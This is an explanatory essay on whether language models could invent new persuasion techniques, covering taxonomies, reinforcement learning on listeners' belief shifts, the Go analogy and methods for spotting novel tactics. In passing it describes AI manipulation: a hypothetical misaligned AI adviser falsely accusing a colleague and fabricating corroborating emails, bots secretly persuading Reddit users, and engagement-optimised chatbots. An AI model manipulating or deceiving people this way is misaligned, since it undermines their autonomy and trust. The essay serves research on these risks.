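# Can AI models invent persuasion techniques that humans have not used?

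## What would count as a new persuasion technique?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous quantities of human text. They can change people's minds, often more effectively than human persuaders in head-to-head comparisons, as Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra note in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026). Whether they do so with techniques that people have not already used is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "new".

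Suppose two waiters want to sell more steak. One knows the menu thoroughly, remembers what each regular likes and can answer every objection. He outsells his colleagues with methods that every waiter knows. The other tells a couple that the steak costs 800 pennies tonight and immediately adds that this is a really good deal. The odd price briefly confuses them, and they hear the reason to buy while they are still working out the price. The psychologists Barbara Price Davis and Eric Knowles introduced this technique to research in 1999 as disrupt-then-reframe. The second waiter may sell no more steak than the first, but his method had no name in the research literature before then. A language model could resemble either waiter, so its success at persuading people would not show whether its technique was new.

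### Persuasion, manipulation and technique

Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether by honest argument or trickery. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer this broad definition because anyone trying to change an opinion, human or machine, is likely to mix the two, and there may be no clear border between them in cases such as the selective use of true facts. They do require that the listener could in principle resist, which excludes outright coercion.

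Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the listener's ability to reason, for example through deception or pressure. Deception, which means causing false beliefs, is only one form of manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that a persuader can exploit someone's emotions without causing any false beliefs. Deception, as Jones and Bergen use the word, doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it includes a model misleading its reader with a statistic it made up by accident. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system whose falsehoods depend on its rewards or instructions.

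These distinctions are harder to apply to a conversation than to define. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Researchers also disagree about how to classify single techniques. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 42 techniques into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It counts as acceptable time pressure, anchoring (giving the listener a first figure as a reference point) and priming, which it describes as often unconscious. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation partly as the exploitation of cognitive biases, so at least some of these techniques would count as manipulation under their definition.

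Whether a technique is new has no bearing on whether it is manipulative. Most old fraud techniques are manipulative, but a doctor could find a new way of explaining surgical risk that is honest and gives patients a better understanding of the odds.

A technique is a way of persuading that someone can describe, repeat and use on other topics. Flattery and citing evidence are both techniques. An argument is specific to its subject. The claim that a bridge would cost more to repair than to replace doesn't help someone sell insurance. A style is how a persuader writes regardless of topic, such as using long sentences, bullet points or unfailingly polite language. Style can help to persuade, and it can become a technique. For example, the list that Wei and colleagues use includes "reciprocity", which covers imitating the listener's way of speaking. This is a matter of wording, but a persuader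 can do it deliberately with anyone, on any subject.

### What people have already written down

Social scientists have catalogued persuasion techniques for decades. In 1967, the sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt listed sixteen ways to get a teenager to study. A parent might promise him a larger allowance, threaten to take away the car, raise the allowance first and ask afterwards, remind him of past sacrifices, or tell him that a mature boy would naturally want to study. Their list began a line of research on "compliance gaining", which concerns what people do more than what they believe.

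The best-known scheme is much shorter. In *Influence*, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini estimates that professional persuaders use thousands of tactics, and he places most of them under six principles. People return favours (reciprocation), stick to what they have already said or done (consistency) and copy others (social proof). They also give way to people they like, to authority, and to the fear that something will run out. He left out plain self-interest, the appeal of a good deal, because he thought it was obvious. Influence at Work's *The Complete Library of Books and Publications by Dr. Robert Cialdini* adds a newer, seventh principle, unity.

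At the other extreme, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found more than 820 strategies in the academic literature in 1994 and reduced them to 64, according to Changing Minds' *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*.

Much research on AI persuasion now uses a list of 40 techniques in 15 families from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024), which compiled them from work in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. One family covers appeals to information, such as evidence and logic. Others cover emotional appeals, praise and encouragement, ways of slanting information such as framing, and unethical tactics such as threats, deception and social sabotage. Researchers use this taxonomy to label each message in a conversation with the techniques it contains. For example, Poungpeth and colleagues analyse a chatbot's reply to a student who is struggling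 with depression. They classify its statement that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode as social proof, and its next sentence, that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, as evidence-based persuasion.

Whether a technique counts as new depends on how detailed the list is that we compare it with. Almost nothing would be new compared with Cialdini's principles, since any trick that makes a listener warm to the persuader falls under liking. Compared with a list of 820 entries, a small variation might qualify. Lists also grow for reasons unrelated to invention. Wei and colleagues split one of Zeng's techniques, "exploiting weakness", into three finer ones to describe their models' behaviour better. One of the three, "belief coercion", is a recent label for telling the listener outright what to conclude, which preachers and sergeants have done for centuries.

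The boundaries between techniques are also unclear. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) started with 45 strategies but merged them into 41 after a pilot showed that some could not be reliably told apart. They had three language models label 10,600 messages in which people asked others to donate to charity. All three models chose the same strategy for only 34% of the messages. An expert who checked 100 of the main model's labels accepted 84, and most of the rest were close calls, such as between an emotional appeal and an appeal to empathy. If labellers disagree this often about familiar techniques, a message that fits no label well is weak evidence of a new technique.

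Petrova and colleagues also found that the broad categories of strategy explained very little about who donated. The categories scored about 0.015 on a scale where 0 means no help with prediction. Most conversations contained most of the common categories, so their presence could not distinguish successful conversations from failed ones, and adding the listener's mood and interest raised the score to 0.082. These findings explain the low score better than an unlisted technique would.

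### How a language model comes to persuade

A language model acquires its ability to persuade in stages. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutorial in which people play the part of a model and go through these stages. Its examples are a convenient guide to them.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word or word fragment (a "token") in a stretch of text and is adjusted slightly when it is wrong. This is repeated across hundreds of billions of words or more. Nobody tells the model to persuade, but the text includes advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches and quarrels, and a model that predicts them well has learned their patterns. The text also includes instruction in persuasion, so the model learns from both examples and explanations of techniques. In the tutorial, the player picks likely next words, and some of the passages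 contain stereotypes or manipulative dialogue, which a model learns along with everything else.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to produce similar ones. Fan and colleagues have the player write messages about losing weight that appeal to logic and to credible sources. Developers can choose examples that have proved persuasive, but the model is still learning to copy them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, picked out 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment and trained models to imitate them.

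Reinforcement learning works differently. The model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. In the usual version for chatbots the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. It can equally come from a change of mind. Wei and colleagues had a model play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, while a second language model played the juror. A language model in this role is a simulated listener. The prosecutor spoke three times, and after each speech the juror stated a probability of conviction. Apart from a small bonus for answering in the right format, the score was

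score = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ the belief after the third speech. If a sceptical juror starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.7, the prosecutor scores 0.6. The training method compares several attempts at the same case and shifts the model towards those that did better than the average.

The score does not depend on what moved the juror's belief. A sound argument, an old trick and something no lawyer has ever said would all score the same if they moved it equally far. Pretraining and fine-tuning, by contrast, reward resemblance to existing text. Jones and Bergen suggest that reinforcement learning could in this way let models discover new shortcuts to persuading people.

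Developers can also use a reward model without training the persuader further. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's view. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects only from replies the model could already write, but it can make a rare tactic common and, over a long conversation, produce a sequence of choices that the model would seldom have made unaided.

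### The standard experiment

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from one kind of experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a political or factual statement, usually from 0 to 100, then have a text conversation with the persuader and rate the statement again. Other participants are randomly assigned to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Opinions change a little on their own, and answering the same question twice can shift the answer, so researchers use the control group to estimate how much ratings would have changed without persuasion.

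If people who talked to the model finish at an average of 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest set of such experiments up to 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted two to ten turns and averaged nine minutes. When the researchers told the models simply to be as persuasive as they could, the average effect was 8.34 points.

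Some studies measure behaviour instead. Petrova and colleagues analysed charity conversations in which the outcome was whether the listener donated part of their earnings from the task. Fan and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to pay a chatbot that requested money, or which hotel to book after it recommended one.

This design is good for showing that a model persuades and by how much, but much less useful for showing how. Researchers can also randomise the technique, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they assigned models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, recast the issue in moral terms or supply many facts. But they took those instructions from existing theories of persuasion, so an experiment of this kind ranks techniques that people already know. If a model used another technique, the total would include its effect, but the experiment would not identify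 the cause.

### Four grades of novelty

People who disagree about whether AI has found new ways to persuade often have different sizes of discovery in mind. This section separates four sizes, using invented examples.

**A new argument can use a known technique.** Suppose a model is asked to persuade a town council to keep its library open. It works out from the heating records that warmth from the library stops the pipes in the fire station next door from freezing, and that insulating the pipes would cost more than running the library. No one in the town had thought of this, but models and people produce new arguments all the time. This one uses the ordinary technique of citing evidence and is useless anywhere else, so it isn't a new technique by the definition above.

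**A new combination or order of known techniques** can count as a new technique. Suppose a model that recruits blood donors settles on a routine. It asks the listener for the best reason *not* to give blood, praises the answer, tells a story about a donor who had the same worry, and only then mentions that supplies are low. Textbooks already describe every step. But if the sequence works better than the same steps in another order, and also works for recruiting school governors, others can describe and reuse the routine. Some well-known human techniques are also defined by the order of their steps. Foot-in-the-door is a small request followed by a large one, and door-in-the-face is a large request, which the listener refuses, followed by a smaller one.

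**A new fit between technique and person.** A model that sells home insulation might learn that customers who correct their own typing errors respond well when it admits uncertainty, while those who never do respond better to an expert's endorsement. Salespeople have always adjusted to the customer, and admitting doubt is an old tactic, but a rule for choosing the appeal based on how someone types would be new. A human salesperson would probably meet too few customers to notice such a weak pattern. Whether the rule counts as a technique is debatable. It meets the definition only if it holds across topics, not just among people who buy insulation.

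A persuasion technique could count as new if it worked through a new psychological route. As far as anyone can tell, the known techniques work through a modest number of routes, such as obligation, trust, fear, the wish to be consistent, and the weighing of reasons. Suppose a model's replies settle into an unusual rhythm of long and short messages, and listeners agree more often when the rhythm is present, whatever the topic and with the facts held constant, even though they like and trust the model no more than before. That would be a new technique and also a discovery about the human mind.

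Only the last of these matches what people usually fear or hope AI will invent. It is also the most open to dispute, because a sceptic could say that the rhythm merely distracts people, as a price in pennies does, and classify it as disrupt-then-reframe. Answering that objection would require an experiment that separated distraction from any other effect the rhythm might have. The middle two are less dramatic but more plausible, since they require only that a system try many arrangements and keep track of what worked.

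### New to whom?

A technique can be absent from one part of the human record and common in another. Checking whether a technique is new therefore means searching the research literature, the practice of people who persuade for a living, and the text the model was trained on.

The literature is the easiest to check, because scholars have already summarised it in lists like those above. But a technique's absence from it is also the weakest evidence that the technique is new, because psychologists learned many of their techniques from salespeople. Cialdini decided that laboratory experiments were not enough and spent nearly three years among professionals, often under a false identity. He answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees, learned to sell encyclopedias and vacuum cleaners, and studied the manuals used to train new salespeople. Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter,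 traces many of the methods it teaches to those years undercover in car dealerships and other sales jobs, where the methods were already familiar. The foot-in-the-door technique, which researchers first tested in 1966, takes its name from door-to-door salesmen. Even disrupt-then-reframe may have been in use on market stalls long before anyone published it.

Comparing a technique with what practitioners already do is therefore a stricter test. No one has a full catalogue of their methods, since they share many of them by word of mouth and the more effective swindlers don't want to publish theirs. But a researcher could ask experienced fundraisers, negotiators and fraud investigators to read a set of transcripts. If none of them recognised the technique, that would be decent evidence that it was new, although only for the trades and countries they came from.

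When people say that a model has gone beyond what it learned from us, most mean that it has produced something absent from its training data. This kind of novelty is the hardest to establish, most obviously because there is so much data to check. Hackenburg and colleagues list about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Llama 3, a family of downloadable models from Meta. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 85,000 years to read it nonstop. The same list gives the amount as "unknown" for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, commercial models that were among the most capable at the time of the study. Outsiders cannot search the training data of these models because the developers keep both its size and its contents secret.

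Full access to the training data would not settle whether a technique is new either. A computer can quickly check whether a particular sentence occurs in the data, but the same technique can be worded in many ways. Thousands of people haggling on a forum may have used it without naming it, and the model could have picked it up from them. To show that the technique was absent, a researcher would have to be able to recognise it in any wording and rule out every passage. If the data contained all the parts of a routine separately but never the whole, it would still be unclear whether the routine counts as being in the data. Text written by chatbots is also spreading across the web and into the training data of later models, which could learn from it a technique that an earlier model invented.

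## Why might a model go beyond its human examples, and why might it not?

Before most of the experiments were run, some people already expected AI to outdo humans at persuasion. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.

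Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, had offered some reasons earlier that year. An AI system can choose among many drafts, as if it had a team of speechwriters. It doesn't tire, has no reputation to protect, and can keep talking to people whom others find exhausting. It can also adjust what it tells one patient based on its dealings with every other patient. But it has no body language and no first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it recommends, and many people distrust new technology.

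Most of these advantages would help the waiter who outsells his colleagues with ordinary methods. Arguments that a model would invent its own methods usually start with the board game Go.

### What happened in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Rulebooks for the modern game go back to the sixth century. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training made it more likely to repeat the moves that won. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, writes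 in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the move showed AI could go beyond mimicking experts and find new strategies.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Such a move is rare but within human reach, since Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Move 37 was also a familiar "shoulder hit", which presses on an opponent's stone from the diagonal, but AlphaGo played it one line further from the edge than was customary. By the grades of novelty above, move 37 is closer to a new use of a known technique than to a new psychological route.

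A later program, AlphaGo Zero, is better evidence that a model can invent. It learned without human games, starting from random moves. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that over millions of games against itself, it learned in days what had taken people thousands of years, and then discovered things they had not. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player. After his defeat, Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

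Human players then learned from the machines. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research that found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program of the same kind came out. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, and young players improved most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. So people could learn at least some of what the programs had found and use it in their own games.

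However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. His measures centre on the opening, such as the first two moves, so they would miss new moves in the middle of the game. But the findings suggest that humans had already found good ways to begin through centuries of trial and error.

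The neuroscientist David Eagleman expects something similar in persuasion, with people improving their arguments by practising against debating bots. Whether people could learn anything new from the bots depends on how closely persuasion resembles Go. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules and an unambiguous score, and it could quickly play millions of games against an opponent that was always as good as itself.

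### Persuasion has no rulebook

A Go program can work out exactly how a move will change the board, but nobody can predict that precisely how, for example, a remark about grandchildren will affect a retired electrician's opinion of pension reform. The closest thing persuasion has to the rules of Go is the way the listener's mind works, which a persuader has to guess.

A language model may be quite good at guessing how a listener will respond, since it has read an enormous number of conversations. But it mostly read them without taking part, so it learned what people tend to say next, which is different from learning how they would have responded to another approach. Its guesses also become less reliable when it plans several turns ahead, because each one depends on the previous one.

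### The score is graded but noisy

Go has a winner and a loser, whereas the agreement ratings in persuasion experiments move for all sorts of reasons. Suppose ratings vary between listeners with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one technique is truly better than another by 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would need

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 1)² ≈ 6,300 listeners per technique,

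or roughly 12,500 conversations to compare two techniques. Reinforcement learning doesn't stop to run a significance test, but it has to learn through the same noise.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries, because a technique it never produces never earns a reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing one exact line from a film. A model that produced the line in 3.5% of attempts before training did so almost always afterwards. One that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced the line before training never learned to.

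On one competition mathematics problem, a model that initially answered correctly 3.9% of the time reached only 10.2% when trained with an all-or-nothing score. When Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit for progress through five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate score can teach a model behaviour that it almost never shows at first.

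This is encouraging for invention, but 3.9% is still only one attempt in 26. When the researchers first trained the model away from the right answer, so that it started at zero, partial credit raised its score on the steps but never got it to a correct solution. They also chose which steps to reward by using the known solution, which nobody could do for an undiscovered persuasion technique.

When a model is trained to persuade, its reward depends on how far the listener's opinion moves. Even a shift from 40 to 43 on a rating scale is rewarded, so training can gradually improve a technique that works slightly in a crude form. Training can't do this for a technique that has no effect until all its parts are in place. Disrupt-then-reframe may be an example, since stating a price in pennies only confuses the listener unless reassurance follows.

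### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, whereas a language model starts with habits from human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes the model beyond those habits. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that it selects and amplifies strategies already present in the pretraining data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts that a model can find a strategy by chance that no demonstration contains. But after training in its own experiment, the model's accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The model had become more reliable but slightly less varied, which is unhelpful for inventing new techniques.

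Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on puzzles that involve shortening strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen. They then rewarded it only for ending on the right letter, and gave it too little room to write out every step. The model began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts that appeared nowhere in its training examples. After the reward training, it could solve some of the hardest puzzles within 16 attempts, although it had previously failed them even with 1,024 attempts at each.

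The result also held, though less strongly, for a larger language model that simplified logic circuits. In seven of nine circuits, that model correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never required.

But the shortcuts depended on what the small model had practised in pretraining. They never reliably appeared when pretraining contained a similar share of shortening steps but fewer of them in a row. Reinforcement learning had created the new shortcuts by combining parts the model had already practised.

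If this carries over to persuasion, we should expect models to find new combinations and sequences of familiar techniques before they find new psychological routes. Human text is full of these techniques, such as compliments, stories and statistics, often used one after another. The comparison is limited because a computer can check a circuit but can't check whether someone has really changed their mind.

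Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried keeping the successful attempts and training the model to imitate them. The model improved faster at first and then stalled, partly because successful attempts contained useless or invalid steps, which it copied too. Reinforcement learning compared successes with failures on the same puzzle and so discouraged steps common in failures. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations has the same weakness, because a conversation that changed someone's mind may include a joke that nearly made it fail.

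### Practice with people is scarce

AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself because an opponent in Go is another player. Persuasion is different because the listener is not another persuader, and a copy of the model playing the listener is not a person. Burtell and Woodside give an example from Diplomacy, a strategy game of alliances and betrayals. One program learned a version without messages entirely by playing itself. It beat people in a two-player form of the game, but it had learned to deal with players like itself and did extremely badly against programs trained on human play.

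Meta introduced Cicero in 2022 to play the version of Diplomacy in which players exchange messages. Knowledge of humans mattered in this version because success depended on dealing with them, and Cicero relied partly on predicting what people intended to do. It came first in an online tournament against 21 people.

Current models get little deliberate practice at changing human minds. Most of what they learn about people comes from text and from reward models. Developers could give them more practice with simulated listeners, such as the juror in Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey trials, or with paid human listeners. Simulated listeners are cheap, but a model that practices on them may learn to exploit quirks that people do not share.

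Real listeners cost less than the argument sometimes implies. A million conversations would take 150,000 hours at nine minutes each, the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Paying participants £10 an hour would cost £1.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Good feedback is harder to get, because paid participants discuss topics that someone else chose, usually with little at stake, and report their opinions minutes later. To find out whether a conversation had changed a vote or a friendship, a developer would have to wait months.

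### Evolution may have left little to find

For as long as humans have talked to each other, persuasive people have had an advantage in winning allies, partners and a larger share of the food. Skill at algebra brought no comparable benefit for most of that time. Human brains should therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than in mathematics or programming, where machines might surpass people sooner.

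Listeners were under pressure as well. Anyone who believed every flatterer would have lost out, so people learned to ask what a speaker stood to gain. The same contest also happens faster through culture, as salespeople copy whatever works for their rivals and customers get used to it. The first e-mails offering a share of a prince's frozen fortune, for example, were presumably more convincing than later ones. On this view, people have already named or used most techniques that work, and a new one would soon lose its effect.

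Ke Jie's remark is an obvious reply to the claim that professionals would already have found everything, since Go players had also competed for centuries without exhausting the game. It is a much weaker reply to the claim about evolution, because nobody's ancestors depended on Go for their survival.

For most of human history, a persuader was someone nearby whose face people could read and who had a reputation to lose. An AI system can write to millions of strangers at once and learn from all of them. Neither human persuasion nor human caution developed under those conditions, so some techniques may work only under them. But the system also lacks many of the means people have in person, such as eye contact, shared meals and the pressure of a group in the room.

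### Where the missing practice could come from

A company with millions of users can get feedback from their conversations without paying them. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft developed in China and that had reached 660 million users by 2020. Its designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and it averaged 23, compared with nine in text conversations between people. Xiaoice shows that a company can build a product around this kind of feedback, although the number of turns doesn't measure whether users changed their minds.

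A seller has an even clearer score, because the customer either buys or doesn't. A shop whose chatbot held a million conversations a day could make 80 comparisons daily, each using 12,500 of them. The shop would mostly learn how to sell its own goods to its own customers, and someone would still have to check whether the lessons applied elsewhere.

A model could develop new persuasion techniques without anyone intending it to. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman worries about a model that talks to the whole world, learns from it, and "subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, replies that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. His experience is fair evidence about professors but weaker evidence about models, because a professor cannot try a thousand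 versions of the same lecture and keep the best one, as a model might with its messages.

More capable models might also need less practice. A model that understood people well enough could work out a promising technique from the psychological literature and get it right almost at once. This is only a conjecture so far, and human psychologists, who know the same literature, still have to test their ideas.

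### Influence without a new technique

A persuader can also search for what works on one person rather than on everyone, by choosing among its drafts based on how that person is likely to react. This might produce a new fit between technique and person, the third grade of novelty above, even if every technique it used was old.

Early evidence that knowing the listener helps a model persuade is thin. Eagleman describes an experiment in which Swiss researchers secretly ran bots on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Bots that had the other person's approximate age, location and politics succeeded 18% of the time, and bots without this information succeeded 17% of the time. The difference is small enough to be noise, though these profiles were much cruder than a detailed model of a person.

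The same experiment included bots trained on the forum's past winning comments, and they reached only 9%. Imitating successful humans more closely seems to have made the bots worse. But the better bots had also learned from human text, so it doesn't follow that they invented anything.

Small improvements can also add up. If ten adjustments each made a persuader 5% more effective, and their effects multiplied, the persuader would be about 63% more effective (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). An average effect of 8.34 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, would become about 13.6. In practice some adjustments would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

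Other advantages come from patience. Burtell and Woodside point out that months may pass between a doctor's reminders to exercise, while an AI system can check in as often as works best. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right for months and then falsely accuses a trusted human colleague. The same AI is behind a think-tank report and many e-mails from constituents that seem to confirm the accusation. Trust, repetition and apparent agreement are all old methods, but few humans have had the time or the access to combine them on this scale. The scenario is an argument, not an experiment, and its author doubts that such an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

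### What each side predicts

If models can invent persuasion techniques, training them on the reactions of real people should eventually produce conversations that existing taxonomies describe poorly, while the models keep getting more persuasive. People should also be able to learn the new techniques from the models, as Go players learned from Go programs. To test this, researchers could give transcripts to one group of experienced fundraisers and not to another. The group that read them should raise more money, including for causes the model had never handled.

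Sceptics would expect the fundraisers to recognise everything in the transcripts and gain little from them. They would also expect a model's gains with simulated listeners to be smaller with real people. If researchers sampled the model a thousand times before its training, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their puzzles, sceptics would expect those samples to already include the best techniques it uses after training.

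Those who expect old techniques to add up agree with the sceptics about the transcripts but still predict large effects. On their view, removing any single technique should make the model only slightly less persuasive, and skilled people should close much of the gap with the model if they get the same facts, the same notes on the listener and as much time as they need.

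## How could anyone tell that a technique is new?

If models find new ways to persuade, existing taxonomies should describe some of their conversations poorly. Most studies that label conversations could not detect this, because the labeller has to choose from a list written beforehand.

### Why a fixed list can't reveal a new technique

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used a language model to label the three main strategies in each transcript, choosing from eight that are common in human persuasion: commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity, scarcity, credibility, evidence and impact. The labels were mostly evidence, credibility and impact. A short list is reasonable for comparing the habits of different models, but this one had no entry for "none of these". If a persuader had used the waiter's trick of quoting a price in pennies, the labeller might have called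 it "impact", and the results would have looked ordinary.

A longer list has the same problem. Petrova and colleagues used a list of 41 strategies, plus nine labels for routine conversation, such as greetings and acknowledgements. If a persuader had found a new way of saying hello that made people generous, it would have been labelled "Greeting", and nothing in the label would have distinguished it from an ordinary hello.

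Adding an "other" label helps, but not if labellers label each message separately. In foot-in-the-door, for example, each request is unremarkable by itself, so a labeller who had never heard of the technique would just mark two requests. Researchers can also extend a list, as Wei and colleagues did to describe their models' behaviour, but someone must first notice that the old labels don't fit.

### Drawing the labels from the transcripts

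The alternative is open coding, in which researchers describe what they see in the transcripts before sorting the descriptions into categories. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) applied a version of this method to debates from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes it. The debates come from a collection released in 2016, so the persuaders were people.

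A language model listed the strategies in each reply, using phrases of one or two words. This produced more than 1,700 phrases, which the model then grouped. The researchers merged and rearranged the groups and removed those with fewer than ten instances. This left ten categories, which the model used to label the replies. Conceding points and showing empathy were associated with success, while attacking the other person's argument and changing the subject were associated with failure.

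The study's method suits its purpose, which was to find out which familiar strategies work, but it would probably have missed a new technique. A phrase such as "odd price" gives little information about why the price is odd. Categories contained an average of 170 phrases, so this one would probably have been placed under "reframing and redefining". If it had kept its own category but occurred only nine times, the researchers would have removed it. The final round of labelling again used a fixed list.

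A much larger study shows how much grouping can leave out. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had a language model describe the persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, most of them false. It produced about 28,000 different descriptions and used them 922,000 times. Two researchers grouped about 9,600 of the descriptions, which accounted for 833,000 uses, into 48 strategies. This left out nearly two thirds of the descriptions but less than a tenth of the uses. The omitted descriptions were used about five times each on average, compared with 87 for the rest. Many were probably odd wordings or mistakes, but a newly discovered tactic would be among them too.

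Dropping rare cases makes sense when the aim is to measure what usually works. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly reduced 50 candidate strategies to 14 categories. But anyone looking for a new technique has to keep the rare cases and read them.

Using open coding, Guo and colleagues found that older lists of propaganda techniques had no direct equivalent for conspiracy theories, vivid imagery or misleading statistics, although none of these is recent.

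Their study also offers a way to look for new combinations. They calculated how often each pair of strategies would appear together by chance, given how common each strategy was, and found that conspiracy theories appeared alongside fabrication and appeals to fear more often than expected. Researchers could repeat this calculation for human and AI persuaders and look for pairs that appear together more often than expected only in the AI's messages.

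*Position* (2025) describes another method, which needs no list. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into many separate features. They pick out the features that predict an outcome, such as how many people engage with a headline, and only then work out what the texts with each feature have in common. This could find a pattern that no coder had thought to look for, but it would not show whether the pattern was new or caused the outcome.

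### From a strange pattern to a candidate

A convincing test would need several more steps after this, and a candidate technique could fail at any of them. Suppose a charity's chatbot encourages people over 60 to book a hearing test, and reinforcement learning on their reactions has made it unusually persuasive. Researchers want to know whether it has invented a new technique.

They first collect 4,000 conversations containing 40,000 chatbot messages. Two coders label each message with one of the 40 techniques in Zeng's taxonomy or with "other", and describe each "other" in a sentence. The coders also read whole conversations for patterns that run across several messages. Both coders label 1,200 messages "other". Most of these are remarks about the weather, but 20 patterns recur.

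In one pattern, which the team calls the planted mistake, the chatbot gets a practical detail slightly wrong. For example, it writes that the clinic is presumably closed at weekends. The listener replies that it opens on Saturdays, and so rebuts an excuse for not going. If no pattern had recurred, the team would have concluded that the chatbot was probably using known techniques well, at least as far as they could tell from this list.

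The team then searches the research literature and whatever training text it can get, using a language model to find passages with a similar meaning even if the wording differs. Eleven of the patterns appear in textbooks under other names. A match shows that the technique is already in that record. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the technique is new, especially for outsiders without access to the training data. For the planted mistake, the team finds thousands of people correcting each other but nobody who seems to have made the mistake on purpose.

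Twelve fundraisers, salespeople, interviewers and fraud investigators then read transcripts containing the nine remaining patterns. They recognise six, so those six are not new, even if no scholar has described them. A retired police interviewer knows the planted mistake as a way of getting suspects to talk, but has never seen anyone use it to change someone's mind. The team keeps it as a possible new use of a known technique.

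Professors would be a poor substitute for practitioners in judging whether a persuasion technique is new. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini et al., 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them on data. Professors reviewed 25 of its hypotheses about what persuades people in online debates and rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The system found, for example, that it helps to widen the range of options the other person thinks they have. But it found its patterns in existing Reddit debates, so debaters were already using these techniques.

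Another check is whether people come up with the technique unaided. In an experiment in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), participants collected points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger gains. A program discovered this in less than five minutes of training, but only one of the 600 people in groups without a program did. For persuasion, researchers could pay a few hundred good salespeople for every hearing test they got someone to book, then check whether any of them planted mistakes in their messages.

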